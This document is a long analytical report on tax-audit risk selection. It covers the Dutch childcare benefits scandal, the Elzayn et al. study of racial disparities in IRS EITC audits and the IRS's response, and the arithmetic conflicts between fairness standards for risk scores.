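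A mistaken audit may do more harm if its effects last, repeat or spread. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the Tax Administration to investigate whether a flag in one year leads to more flags in later years, and whether its effects carry over to other taxes or to the administration's other work. It also wants the administration to stop automatically sharing the data or risk profiles of flagged people with other public bodies. A person can usually answer a question about one return, but a risk label passed to another office is harder to answer because the person may not know it exists.

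The guidance also tells the administration to assess the consequences as a whole, which matters for the American cases. A request for a missing receipt is a light check on its own, but it is hard to describe it that way when it comes with a seven-month hold on a third of someone's annual income, even if the letter itself is routine.

The authority's main example concerns chronically ill or disabled people with relatively low incomes and large deductions for medical costs. A rule that flags high deductions relative to income may find many errors, but it can also select the same honest people repeatedly, because a lasting illness produces large bills every year. In a case before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023, the system had flagged a woman's return because her medical and transport deductions were high for her income and because the administration had corrected her return for an earlier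 year.

The effect of such a rule builds up quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chronically ill man files a correct return every year and has a 20% chance of a check each time. Over ten years he can expect two checks, and his chance of at least one is 89%. An ordinary compliant taxpayer with a 0.67% chance each year, as in the earlier example, has about a 6.5% chance of at least one check over the same period. Both figures assume that the years are independent. If the man loses a valid deduction one year because he can't find a receipt, and that correction makes another flag more likely, his risk is higher.

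The Dutch authority expects the Tax Administration to change or drop any selection rule or checking policy that causes significant effects of this kind. It would accept a new law to permit them only if that were necessary, for example to fight fraud.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The worst known case of harm from a tax authority's checks involved childcare benefits rather than tax returns. The Dutch Tax Administration pays these benefits to help working parents with the cost of childcare. For more than a decade, until 2019, its benefits department stopped payments to tens of thousands of parents and demanded money back, in many cases after a minor mistake or none at all. Families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), and the government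 resigned the following month.

From 2013 the department used a self-learning model to score applications for the allowance, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials also found families without the model. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped the allowance for all the parents who used that agency.

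The recovery policy made a check ruinous. Officials read the law as all or nothing, and the highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. If a mother had received €10,000 for the year but could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share of the childcare bill, she could have to repay all €10,000. If officials also decided that she had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, they could refuse her an affordable payment plan.

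The model helped determine who came under suspicion, and it exposed people without Dutch nationality to more of it. How much a suspected family lost depended on the recovery rules. The damage can't be divided exactly between the two, but those rules would have led to crushing debts even if the selection tool had been perfectly fair. Under proportionate rules, most families flagged by mistake would have faced some paperwork and, at worst, a much smaller repayment.

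### What fewer audits would cost

A tax authority could spare more people the harm of a mistaken audit by doing fewer audits, but that would leave other people worse off. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* puts the annual US tax gap at $688 billion. Guyton and colleagues cite IRS research on returns for 2006 to 2008, which found that between 43% and 50% of EITC claimants had claimed too much. Other taxpayers bear these losses, and a wrong claim sometimes harms a member of the claimant's family too. For example, an uncle's false claim for a child may delay the mother's valid one.

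Audits can also raise more than the tax they find. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* examined about 7,500 self-employed US taxpayers. Those who had to pay extra tax after an audit reported 64% more taxable income the next year than they would have without the audit. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, an Italian study, compared audited people with similar unaudited ones and also found a lasting rise in reported income.

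Neither study found this benefit when the audit uncovered nothing. In Italy, people whose audit produced no extra income to tax did not become more compliant. In the United States, such people reported about 15% less income the next year than they would have without an audit, and 21% less after three years, according to *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (2020). *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (2020), which uses random audits in Norway, describes a possible reason, called the approval effect. Someone who passes an audit may conclude that the authority is unlikely to catch evasion, and then report less honestly.

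That doesn't mean honest people start cheating after a mistaken audit. Examiners miss some evasion, so the group found to owe no extra tax includes people who hid income without being caught, and they may be the ones who learn that they can hide more. The American result also may not apply to most EITC claimants, because self-employed people have more freedom than employees over what they report.

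An authority's choice of which audits to give up affects both revenue and fairness. If it replaces an audit of a correct return with one that finds an error, it spares a compliant taxpayer and can expect more tax both now and later. Halving the number of audits without choosing them better also spares some compliant people, but it loses the later tax that successful audits bring in.

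## Unequal audit rates when the authority does not know race

The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so it cannot count how many of the people it audits are Black. For years the evidence was indirect. In 2021, for example, TIGTA found that the IRS was auditing a disproportionate number of EITC returns from five southern states. Outside researchers could not investigate much further, because tax returns are private and the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2023), Treasury economists let a Stanford team analyze anonymized tax records after President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their work affects racial equity.

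Elzayn and colleagues estimate in a February 2025 *Quarterly Journal of Economics* study that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They used about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, the 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and the nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each return's main filer was Black from the filer's first name, surname and census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. Mortgage applications show how common a first name is among Black people and among others, and census data give similar information for surnames and block groups.

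The calculation uses Bayes' rule. For a first name F, a surname S and a block group G, it multiplies four numbers:

P(Black) × P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black)

It then does the same for "not Black" and divides the first product by the sum of the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a man's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, his surname is three times as common, and a Black person is four times as likely as anyone else to live in his block group. About 12% of the population is Black, so the starting odds are 12 to 88. Multiplying those odds by 24 (2 × 3 × 4) gives a probability of about 77% that he is Black.

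Multiplying in this way assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, which is not quite true because relatives who share a surname often live near each other. To check the results, the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The probabilities were roughly right on average, though somewhat too low for EITC claimants.

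They are much less reliable for individuals. If an analyst labeled everyone with a probability of at least 50% as Black, the analyst would miss 32% of the Black taxpayers in the North Carolina data, and 35% of the people labeled Black would not be Black. The team therefore used the probabilities instead of labels.

### Two estimates that bracket the gap

The probabilities can produce two different estimates of the gap in audit rates. Suppose 10,000 taxpayers each have an 80% probability of being Black, based on their names and addresses, and another 10,000 each have a 20% probability. The researcher knows these probabilities and the total number of audits in each group, but not the number of audits by race.

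| | Black taxpayers audited | Other taxpayers audited | All audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% group | 288 of 8,000 | 32 of 2,000 | 320 |
| 20% group | 60 of 2,000 | 80 of 8,000 | 140 |
| Total | 348 of 10,000 | 112 of 10,000 | 460 |

The true rates are 3.48% and 1.12%, a gap of 2.36 percentage points.

The first method, the probabilistic estimator, divides each audit by race according to the taxpayer's probability of being Black. It assigns Black taxpayers 80% of the 320 audits in the first group and 20% of the 140 in the second, for a total of 284 audits and an audit rate of 2.84%. The remaining 176 audits give other taxpayers a rate of 1.76%, so the estimated gap is 1.08 percentage points. This is too small because Black taxpayers actually received 90% of the audits in the first group, not 80%.

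The second method, the linear estimator, draws a line through the two groups' audit rates, which rise from 1.4% to 3.2% as the probability of being Black rises from 20% to 80%. Extending the line gives an audit rate of 0.8% at a probability of zero and 3.8% at 100%, a gap of 3 percentage points. This is too large because taxpayers of both races had higher audit rates in the 80% group. Something else about that group, perhaps lower incomes, attracted audits, but the method counts the whole difference between the groups as an effect of race.

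Elzayn and colleagues prove that these errors follow a general pattern. Let D be the true gap, Y whether the IRS audited a return, B whether the filer is Black, and b the estimated probability. With accurate probabilities and a large sample:

- probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)
- linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black people more often. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. If only one were positive, both estimates could be too low or both too high.

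Two patterns suggest that both covariances are positive. Black adults marry less often than others, and unmarried people who claim the EITC face more audits, a difference that names and addresses only partly capture. Some research also finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes on average, which could expose them to more audits. In the North Carolina records, both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. For people who did not claim the credit, the second covariance was indistinguishable from zero, so the higher estimate for them may not be an upper limit.

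The same records allow a direct check using self-reported race. After the team weighted the records to resemble the national population, the gap was 1.28 points, within the national range of 0.81 to 1.34. The team also found similar results with other ways of estimating race and for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

### The size of the gap

| Taxpayers | Estimate | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, others | Gap in points | Ratio |
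|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Lower | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| All | Higher | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 | 4.7 |
| EITC claimants | Lower | 2.99% | 1.04% | 1.95 | 2.9 |
| EITC claimants | Higher | 3.73% | 0.85% | 2.89 | 4.4 |
| Did not claim the EITC | Lower | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| Did not claim the EITC | Higher | 0.47% | 0.29% | 0.18 | 1.6 |

Almost all of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers comes from audits by mail. The IRS chose both groups for in-person audits at similar rates. About 70% of the gap comes from audits that began before the IRS paid the refund, so Black taxpayers were also more likely to have a refund frozen.

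The gap is widest among unmarried men with dependents who claim the EITC, at more than 4 percentage points. GAO puts the audit rate for Black men in this group at about 14 times the rate for all taxpayers, compared with about six times for other men. The father in the earlier example, whose daughter moved in with him in January, is in the group with the highest audit risk if he is Black.

These findings don't establish that anyone at the IRS meant to single out Black taxpayers. Software selects most EITC returns for audit, and race is not one of its inputs. Elzayn and colleagues are therefore confident that the IRS did not treat otherwise identical EITC returns differently by race. They can't rule that out for higher-income taxpayers, whose returns examiners may choose by hand. If identical EITC returns get identical treatment, the gap in audit rates must come from differences between the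 returns and from how the software handles them.

### More claims for the credit

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits EITC returns more often, but this can explain only part of the gap in audit rates, because the rates also differ between Black and other claimants. By the lower estimate, 32% of Black taxpayers claimed the credit for 2014, compared with 17% of others, and the IRS audited 1.44% of claimants but only 0.31% of everyone else.

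In Elzayn and colleagues' preferred calculation, unequal audit rates among claimants account for 70% to 73% of the total gap. Differences in how often people claim account for 20% to 21%, and unequal audit rates among people who don't claim account for the rest.

Official documents usually quote another figure from the study, 78%, and don't describe it consistently. It comes from an alternative calculation that uses Black taxpayers' claim rate as the reference. The gap among claimants is 1.95 points, and 32% of Black taxpayers are claimants, so the gap accounts for about 0.63 of the total 0.81 points, or 78%. With the other taxpayers' claim rate of 17%, the same gap accounts for 0.34 points, or 41%. Across all the versions the team tried, the share ranges from 32% to 83%.

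GAO's detailed account correctly attributes 78% of the total gap to the gap within EITC returns. Its summary attributes the 78% to "audits of EITC returns", which seems to include the effect of claiming the EITC more often. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* (2023) sets aside 14% for differences in claiming and then describes the 78% as a share of the remainder. But 14%, 78% and the other 8% add up to 100%, so all three are shares of the total.

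Both agencies relied on the January 2023 working paper, in which Elzayn and colleagues called unequal rates among claimants the main source of the gap. In the published article, they called these unequal rates "an important driver", which fits the range of results better. The choice of calculation also affects which remedy looks most promising. The Congressional Research Service cites preliminary work by IRS researchers suggesting that equalizing audit rates between Black and other EITC claimants would narrow the total gap no more than equalizing rates between claimants and everyone else.

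### More underreported tax

Black claimants might also face more audits because they underreport more tax. To test this, Elzayn and colleagues compared audit rates for people who had underreported similar amounts. They used the random audits to estimate how underreporting varies by race among all EITC claimants, then combined this with the results of ordinary audits.

The IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants at every level of unpaid tax, from people who owed nothing extra to those who owed the most. So although Black claimants tended to underreport more, that can't explain the whole gap.

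Because the IRS audits fewer than 1.5% of EITC returns, the team also considered whether the very largest errors might explain the gap. They imagined selecting returns with perfect knowledge of how much unpaid tax each audit would find, starting with the largest amounts. This would reverse the gap, with audits of 0.74% of Black claimants and 1.63% of others, because the people with the most unpaid tax were disproportionately not Black.

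The IRS can't use the perfect tool, because it must predict errors before it can find them. The team therefore trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on most of the random audits of EITC returns and tested it on the rest. When the model ranked returns by predicted unpaid tax, the audit rates were 0.45% for Black claimants and 1.71% for others. Having to predict errors therefore doesn't in itself produce the gap in the IRS's actual audits.

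### Wrongly claimed credits or total unpaid tax

Elzayn and colleagues then kept the number of audits the same but instead ranked returns by how much the taxpayer had wrongly claimed in refundable credits, and the gap reappeared.

| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black EITC claimants | Audit rate, other EITC claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 2.99% | 1.04% |
| Predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
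| Actual wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Actual total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The two objectives favor different kinds of error. Suppose a mother claims a son who lived mostly with his grandmother, and so receives $5,000 too much in credits. Suppose also that a plumber hides $80,000 of income, which makes him look poor enough for the EITC. He owes $20,000 in extra tax, but only $3,000 of that is a wrongly claimed credit. A tool that looks for wrongly claimed credits ranks the mother first, while one that looks for all unpaid tax ranks the plumber first.

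The random audits show the same contrast on a larger scale. If the IRS perfectly identified the largest wrong credit claims, 80% of the returns it selected would include a child or other dependent whom the taxpayer could not claim. If it perfectly identified the returns with the most unpaid tax, 86% would include underreported business income. A wrong claim can't cost more than the maximum credit, but there is no such limit on the tax someone can avoid by hiding income.

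Audit rates differ by race because these errors are not equally common in all racial groups. By the lower estimate, 27% of Black claimants' returns wrongly included a dependent, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. Claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

The tax rules probably explain some of the difference in errors over dependents. A married man can claim his wife's child as a stepchild, but a man who lives with his girlfriend and helps raise her child generally can't claim the child for the EITC. This rule affects Black parents more often because they are less likely to be married. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) argues that the law no longer fits the way many families live, and that only Congress can change it.

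Elzayn and colleagues did not run the IRS's own models, and confidentiality rules limit what they can say about those models. Their case that the IRS's objective contributes to the gap is indirect but strong. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a system for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits, and it accounts for 78.5% of the gap among claimants. The team's model for predicting incorrect credit claims produces nearly the same audit rates by race as the IRS's real selections. The IRS is also far more likely to audit returns with high predicted credit errors, while this tendency is much weaker for returns with high predicted unpaid tax.

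### What a different objective would cost

Pursuing total unpaid tax would lead to more difficult audits. The IRS spends an average of $23 of examiner time auditing an EITC return without substantial business income, and $370 auditing one with such income. In the simulation, selecting returns by predicted unpaid tax instead of predicted credit errors raises the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%.

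| Simulated effect per year, with the same number of EITC audits | Target: wrong credits | Target: total unpaid tax |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners' time | $13 million | $134 million |
| Unpaid tax detected | $2.3 billion | $4.1 billion |

The extra tax is about 15 times the extra cost, and still about six times with the much higher costs of random research audits. Fewer audited taxpayers would be Black, and more audits would concern business income instead of children.

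The IRS could not make this change immediately, because at these costs $13 million would pay for only about a tenth as many audits of the new kind, and those audits need more experienced examiners. Elzayn and colleagues expect that in the short term the IRS would have to audit fewer EITC returns. If it kept the present share of business returns and looked for total unpaid tax within that limit, it would audit more Black taxpayers than without the limit, but still fewer than now.

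The simulated revenue is also probably too high. It counts the tax that examiners would recommend, not what the IRS would collect after appeals and unpaid bills. It relies on what thorough random audits found, and an ordinary audit by mail may miss some of that. On the other side of the comparison, audits of credits are cheap partly because the IRS can disallow a claim when nobody replies, even if the claim was correct.

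The new target would not obviously spare more people with correct returns. Some underreporting appears on 90% of the returns selected by the model that targets total unpaid tax, and on 89% of those selected by the model that targets wrong credits, so about one in ten audits would turn up no unpaid tax under either objective. The change would mainly affect which kinds of taxpayers the IRS audits, and how much tax it finds when a return does underreport tax.

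### Data that predict less well for some families

The IRS's objective also explains only part of the gap. A perfect tool for finding wrong credit claims would leave a gap of 1.08 points between Black and other claimants, but the actual gap is 1.95. The team's imperfect prediction model produces a gap of 1.75, which suggests that prediction errors add to the gap that wrong claims alone would create.

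The team found such errors in a risk measure that the Dependent Database uses to predict whether a taxpayer has claimed a child who doesn't qualify. Among people whose claims were valid, the measure marked about 5% of Black taxpayers as high-risk, compared with 3% of others. It also missed 76% of invalid claims by Black taxpayers, compared with 84% of those by others. Both differences tend to increase audits of Black taxpayers, including some whose children do qualify.

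One possible reason for the gap is that the birth records the IRS uses to check parentage often lack the father's Social Security number. It was missing for 54% of the returns on which Black taxpayers claimed children for the EITC, compared with 37% of other returns. Mothers' numbers were missing at almost the same rate for both groups, about 15%. The software can't distinguish a father whose name is not in the records from a man with no connection to the child. This is consistent with the finding that the gap is widest among single men with dependents, but it doesn't prove that missing records cause the gap.

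The simulation suggests that the IRS could narrow the gap without changing its objective. The team removed six of the 20 most important features from the model that predicts wrong credits. These six were distributed very unevenly by race. Without them, the model performed about as well at the IRS's actual audit rate, and the gap was substantially smaller. The IRS might not be able to drop the same six from its own system, because the two models are not identical.

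The team tested other explanations and found less support for them. Adjusting for income, family type and whether people prepared their own returns reduced the gap among claimants only from 1.95 points to about 1.4. Leaving out audits that began because two people had claimed the same child made little difference. Ranking returns by the chance of an error, instead of its expected size, did not explain the gap either.

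IRS officials have also blamed dishonest tax preparers. They told the Treasury advisory subcommittee that Black people made up 26% of EITC claimants who used high-risk preparers, compared with 20% of all EITC claimants. The subcommittee could not verify that this contributed to the higher audit rate. Elzayn and colleagues' adjustment does not settle the matter, because it accounts for whether people prepared their own returns but not for whether their preparers were honest.

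### Correct returns and race

The study reports "false positive" rates of 2.2% for Black claimants and 0.9% for others in its simulated credit model. A false positive here is anyone the model selects whom a perfect tool would pass over in favor of larger errors, and many of these people had still claimed too much. The study does not count how many Black and other taxpayers the IRS wrongly flagged.

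The closest evidence comes from the comparison of people who had underreported similar amounts. In the lowest band, EITC claimants with less than $1 of unpaid tax, the IRS also audited Black claimants at a higher rate. If that estimate is right, among claimants with correct returns, Black claimants were more likely to be audited than non-Black claimants.

Default audits make the size of this difference uncertain. The IRS records a default as an error, so the comparison puts people who lost a valid credit by default in a higher band. The estimate for the lowest band therefore probably misses some wrongly flagged people of every race. It would miss a larger share of those who are Black if, as IRS officials told GAO, Black taxpayers are less likely to respond.

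### The IRS's response

The IRS began its own research in January 2023, the month the working paper appeared. In May, Danny Werfel, then the commissioner, acknowledged that the agency's methods for selecting EITC returns produced racial disparities. IRS researchers pointed to outdated models and poor data on where children live and who they are related to. They also found that the IRS had selected too many returns in certain weeks. Because people who claim the EITC late in the season differ from those who file early, this scheduling had added to the disparities. The IRS had largely fixed the scheduling problem by late 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service.

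In September 2023 Werfel promised Congress substantially fewer mail audits of refundable credits. He said the IRS had changed how it assessed where children lived, and that tests suggested the change would find more unpaid tax and reduce disparities. He also announced pilots of two other ways to select EITC returns. Fortune (2024) reports that in May 2024 the agency described these efforts in its annual update, along with closer checks on wealthy people and large companies.

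GAO's review of the Dependent Database, published the same month, found that some of the system's risk scores varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. GAO warned that these scores could skew selection but did not measure their effect on audits. The racial gap is widest among single men with dependents, so the scores would be a sensible place to look for a cause. FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias* reports that GAO found no evidence that the IRS had ever comprehensively reviewed the system's rules and filters.

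EITC audits fell 53% in fiscal year 2024. But TIGTA reports that the division responsible for most of them started 160,107 audits of other returns that year, up from 64,526, so its total barely changed. Nearly all the audits the division planned were of people with incomes below $400,000. TIGTA gives no racial breakdown of the new audits, so the published figures can't be used to work out how much the shift narrowed the overall gap.

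Reducing the number of audits can narrow the gap in audit rates between groups without making selection fairer. If the IRS cut EITC audits by 53% but selected returns exactly as it did for 2014, the rates would fall, by the lower estimate, from 2.99% to 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.49% for others. The gap would shrink by more than half, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely as others to be audited.

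Changes to the selection tools could reduce that ratio. The scoring model that the IRS introduced in 2024 works within the existing Dependent Database process, so it still depends on the same flags. Of the two pilots, the eligibility model would replace those flags, and the business-expense model tests Elzayn and colleagues' proposal to look beyond credits. The IRS told TIGTA that focusing on larger businesses might reduce the share of Black taxpayers among those it could audit.

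The agency has also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing numbers. Mothers' numbers improved the most, but the study found that these were missing almost equally often for Black and other claimants. Fathers' numbers are still often missing, and more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers. The IRS has been testing other sources for them, such as health insurance tax forms.

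### Progress in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 TIGTA reported that the IRS had not set a goal for reducing racial disparities. The agency had done a preliminary analysis of its new scoring model but said it was too early to publish the results. It planned to wait until most of the audits had closed and then estimate the race of audited taxpayers from names and addresses, as Elzayn and colleagues had. It had not decided what to do with the results, beyond making "appropriate adjustments". The IRS agreed to define measures and to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

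Officials said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. TIGTA objected that it was unclear how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race. One way is to use random audits, as Elzayn and colleagues did to compare claimants with similar amounts of unpaid tax. The IRS could then set a goal without requiring equal audit rates for every group.

In September 2024, the Treasury advisory subcommittee had asked the IRS to go further by collecting data on race, apologizing to Black taxpayers, letting outside researchers check its work and routinely testing its algorithms for bias. The subcommittee called the changes to selection promising but could not tell from the available data whether they would work.

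The IRS had planned to produce much of the missing evidence by now. It expected preliminary results from the business-expense pilot in June 2025 and results from the other pilot about a year after its start in fiscal year 2025. It told GAO it would finish checking the reliability of the child custody and birth databases by July 2025 and analyze selected cases for demographic inequity by September 2025. Guidance on using equity research to plan audits was due in January 2026. In July 2026 GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open, and its latest notes on them were from January 2025.

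The funding for moving examiners to more complex returns has since shrunk. The Inflation Reduction Act originally provided the IRS with about $80 billion in extra funding, including $46 billion for enforcement. By March 2025, Congress had reduced the total to $37.6 billion, including $3.8 billion for enforcement, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). The firm doubted that the expansion of high-income audits would continue under the new administration.

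EITC claims have nevertheless remained a smaller part of the IRS's audit work, so Black claimants are probably less likely to be audited than they were in 2014. Whether they are still about three times as likely to be audited as other claimants depends on the new scoring model. The IRS had not published its analysis of that model by race when TIGTA reported.

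## Which rates should be equal between groups

IRS officials described to TIGTA a standard under which taxpayers with similar noncompliance face a similar risk of audit. This is one of several ways to judge how a selection tool treats two groups, and a tool can rarely meet all of them at once.

In an invented example, groups A and B have 10,000 taxpayers each. In group A, 20% of returns are materially wrong, compared with 10% in group B. The tool's score for each return is its estimate of the chance that the return is wrong, and the authority audits every return that scores 40% or more.

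| Score | Returns in A | Wrong returns in A | Returns in B | Wrong returns in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,100 | 880 | 300 | 240 |
| 40% | 300 | 120 | 650 | 260 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 0% | 3,600 | 0 | 6,550 | 0 |

The authority therefore audits 1,400 returns in A, of which 1,000 are wrong, and 950 in B, of which 500 are wrong. Five standards apply to these figures:

- Equal audit rates: the same share of each group faces an audit, so P(audit | A) = P(audit | B). The example fails, with 14% in A and 9.5% in B.
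- Equal detection: people with wrong returns face the same chance of an audit, so P(audit | wrong, A) = P(audit | wrong, B). This chance, the true positive rate, is 50% in both groups.
- Equal risk for compliant people: people with correct returns face the same chance of an audit, so P(audit | correct, A) = P(audit | correct, B). This is the false positive rate, and it is 5% in both groups.
- Equally reliable flags: the same share of audited returns is wrong, so P(wrong | audit, A) = P(wrong | audit, B). This share is the tool's precision. The example fails, with 71% in A and 53% in B.
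- Calibration: a score means the same in each group, so P(wrong | score, A) = P(wrong | score, B) for every score. The example passes. Among returns that score 40%, for instance, 40% are wrong in both groups.

### Equal audit rates

The argument for equal audit rates is that an audit burdens a person in group A about as much as a person in group B, and that belonging to a group is no reason to bear more of that burden. If these claims are true, the tax agency should audit the same share of each group.

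But this argument doesn't account for whether the returns are wrong. As Black and colleagues point out, even a perfectly accurate tool would fail the standard unless the groups misreported at the same rate. In the example, a perfect tool with enough examiners would audit 20% of A and 10% of B. To equalize the rates while keeping the present total of 2,350 audits, the authority would have to replace 225 returns from A that score 40% with 225 from B that score 20%. It would find 45 fewer wrong returns, and the audit risk for people who filed correctly would fall to 3.3% in A and rise to 7% in B.

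A difference in audit rates is more useful as a warning sign, because an authority can measure it without knowing which returns were wrong. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, which examined how the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) checked student grants. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple rule to look for students who claimed a grant for living away from their parents but didn't live at the address they gave. The rule gave higher scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those who lived near their parents. The researchers compared how often it rated students with different backgrounds as high-risk. They could not compare error rates for nearly as many students, because DUO had established the truth for only 3,179 of the 298,882 in their data.

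### Equal detection and equal risk for compliant people

Supporters of equal detection can argue that the law binds everyone alike and that its force depends partly on the chance of getting caught, so two people who break the same rule should face the same chance. The argument's weakness is that it treats all wrong returns as the same offense. A tool that catches half the wrong returns in each group meets the standard even if it catches the small errors in one group and the large errors in the other. The standard also doesn't limit audits of compliant people. A tool could catch 50% of the wrong returns in both groups while auditing 5% of compliant people in group A and 20% in group B.

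Equal false positive rates directly address the harm of auditing people whose returns are correct. These people have done nothing to deserve an audit, and an audit burdens them about equally in both groups, so their chance of being audited shouldn't depend on their group. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) object for a similar reason when one group's innocent members get higher scores, since they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

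Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object that a false positive rate depends heavily on who else is in the group. Suppose 9,000 people with simple, correct returns join group B, and the tool flags none of them. B's false positive rate halves from 5% to 2.5%, but the same 450 compliant people still get audit letters. An authority could also equalize the rates by making its tool worse. Using data on criminal defendants in Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel discarded information about Black defendants until the false positive rates for Black and white defendants matched. This lowered the chance that the score ranked a Black reoffender above a Black non-reoffender from 76% to 57%, where random guessing would give 50%.

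This objection shows that unequal false positive rates (FPRs) don't prove that the authority applies a double standard. But the rates still measure how the cost of mistakes falls on compliant people in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives a formula for criminal penalties that also applies to audits. If a mistaken audit costs a compliant person an amount c, the average cost per compliant person in a group is c × FPR, and the difference between groups A and B is c × (FPR in A − FPR in B). If c is $300, rates of 5% in A and 2% in B would mean average losses of $15 and $6 per compliant person.

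### Equally reliable flags and equally meaningful scores

The argument for equal precision is that an audit intrudes on a person's affairs, so the state needs evidence to justify it, and the strength of evidence required should not depend on the person's group. In the example, flags are right 71% of the time in group A and 53% in group B, so the authority seems to accept weaker evidence in group B.

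The screening applies the same 40% cutoff to everyone. Precision is lower in group B because 650 of the 950 audited returns there score only 40%, compared with 300 of the 1,400 in group A. The argument is about the minimum grounds for an audit, but precision measures their average strength.

Calibration matters because examiners and software treat people with the same score alike, which is fair only if the score means the same thing in both groups. Otherwise, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe, anyone using the scores has an incentive to also consider the person's group.

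Calibrated scores can still be crude enough to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of US banks refusing loans to people in certain neighborhoods. A tax authority could do something similar by ignoring the contents of each return and scoring everyone by their district's average error rate. If people in A and B misreport equally often within each district, these scores are calibrated. But the authority would audit careful taxpayers in high-error districts and miss careless ones elsewhere. If most members of A live in high-error districts, they would receive most of the mistaken audits.

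### Why the standards conflict

These standards conflict because of arithmetic, so better programming alone cannot reconcile them. Let p be the share of a group's returns that are wrong, TPR the true positive rate and PPV the precision. As a share of the whole group, the tool flags p × TPR returns that are wrong and (1 − p) × FPR that are correct. Precision is the wrong returns' share of all these flags:

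PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Rearranging this gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

A group's false positive rate equals the odds that a return is wrong, times the ratio of false flags to correct ones, times the true positive rate. If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, the last two terms are equal. The odds that a return is wrong are 0.25 in A and 0.11 in B, so the false positive rates must differ. With a precision of 71% and a true positive rate of 50%, the false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 5% in A and 0.11 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.2% in B. Compliant people in A are then more than twice as likely to face an audit as those in B.

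Equalizing precision in this way would spare 250 compliant people in B an audit, but the tool would need better information to tell them apart from the misreporters. With the tool's present scores, the authority could equalize precision only by raising the cutoff for B, auditing the 300 returns that score 80% and about 82 of those that score 40%. In both groups, 71% of flagged returns would then contain misreporting, but the share of misreporters detected in B would fall from 50% to 27%.

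| How the authority selects | Audit rate, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff | 14% and 9.5% | 50% and 50% | 5% and 5% | 71% and 53% |
| Equal audit rates | 11.75% and 11.75% | 45.5% and 54.5% | 3.3% and 7% | 77% and 46% |
| Equal precision, better information on B | 14% and 7% | 50% and 50% | 5% and 2.2% | 71% and 71% |
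| Equal precision, present scores | 14% and 3.8% | 50% and 27% | 5% and 1.2% | 71% and 71% |

The authority could instead keep precision and false positive rates equal and let detection rates differ. With a false positive rate of 5% and precision of 71% in both groups, the tool would have to catch 1,125 wrong returns in B, which has only 1,000. The authority would therefore have to lower the false positive rate in A to 2.2%, which would cut A's detection rate from 50% to 22%. Chouldechova suggests that, at least in some cases, it may be better to give up equal precision and equalize both error rates.

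Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related result about the scores themselves. Three conditions can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups misreport at the same rate: calibration, the same average score for compliant people in each group, and the same average score for people who misreport. In the example the scores are calibrated, but compliant people score about 13% on average in A and 7% in B, and people who misreport average 48% and 40%. These averages differ even though both error rates are equal between the groups at the 40% cutoff, so a different cutoff could make the error rates unequal. The theorem also covers approximate equality, and it applies to scores that people assign by hand as well as to software.

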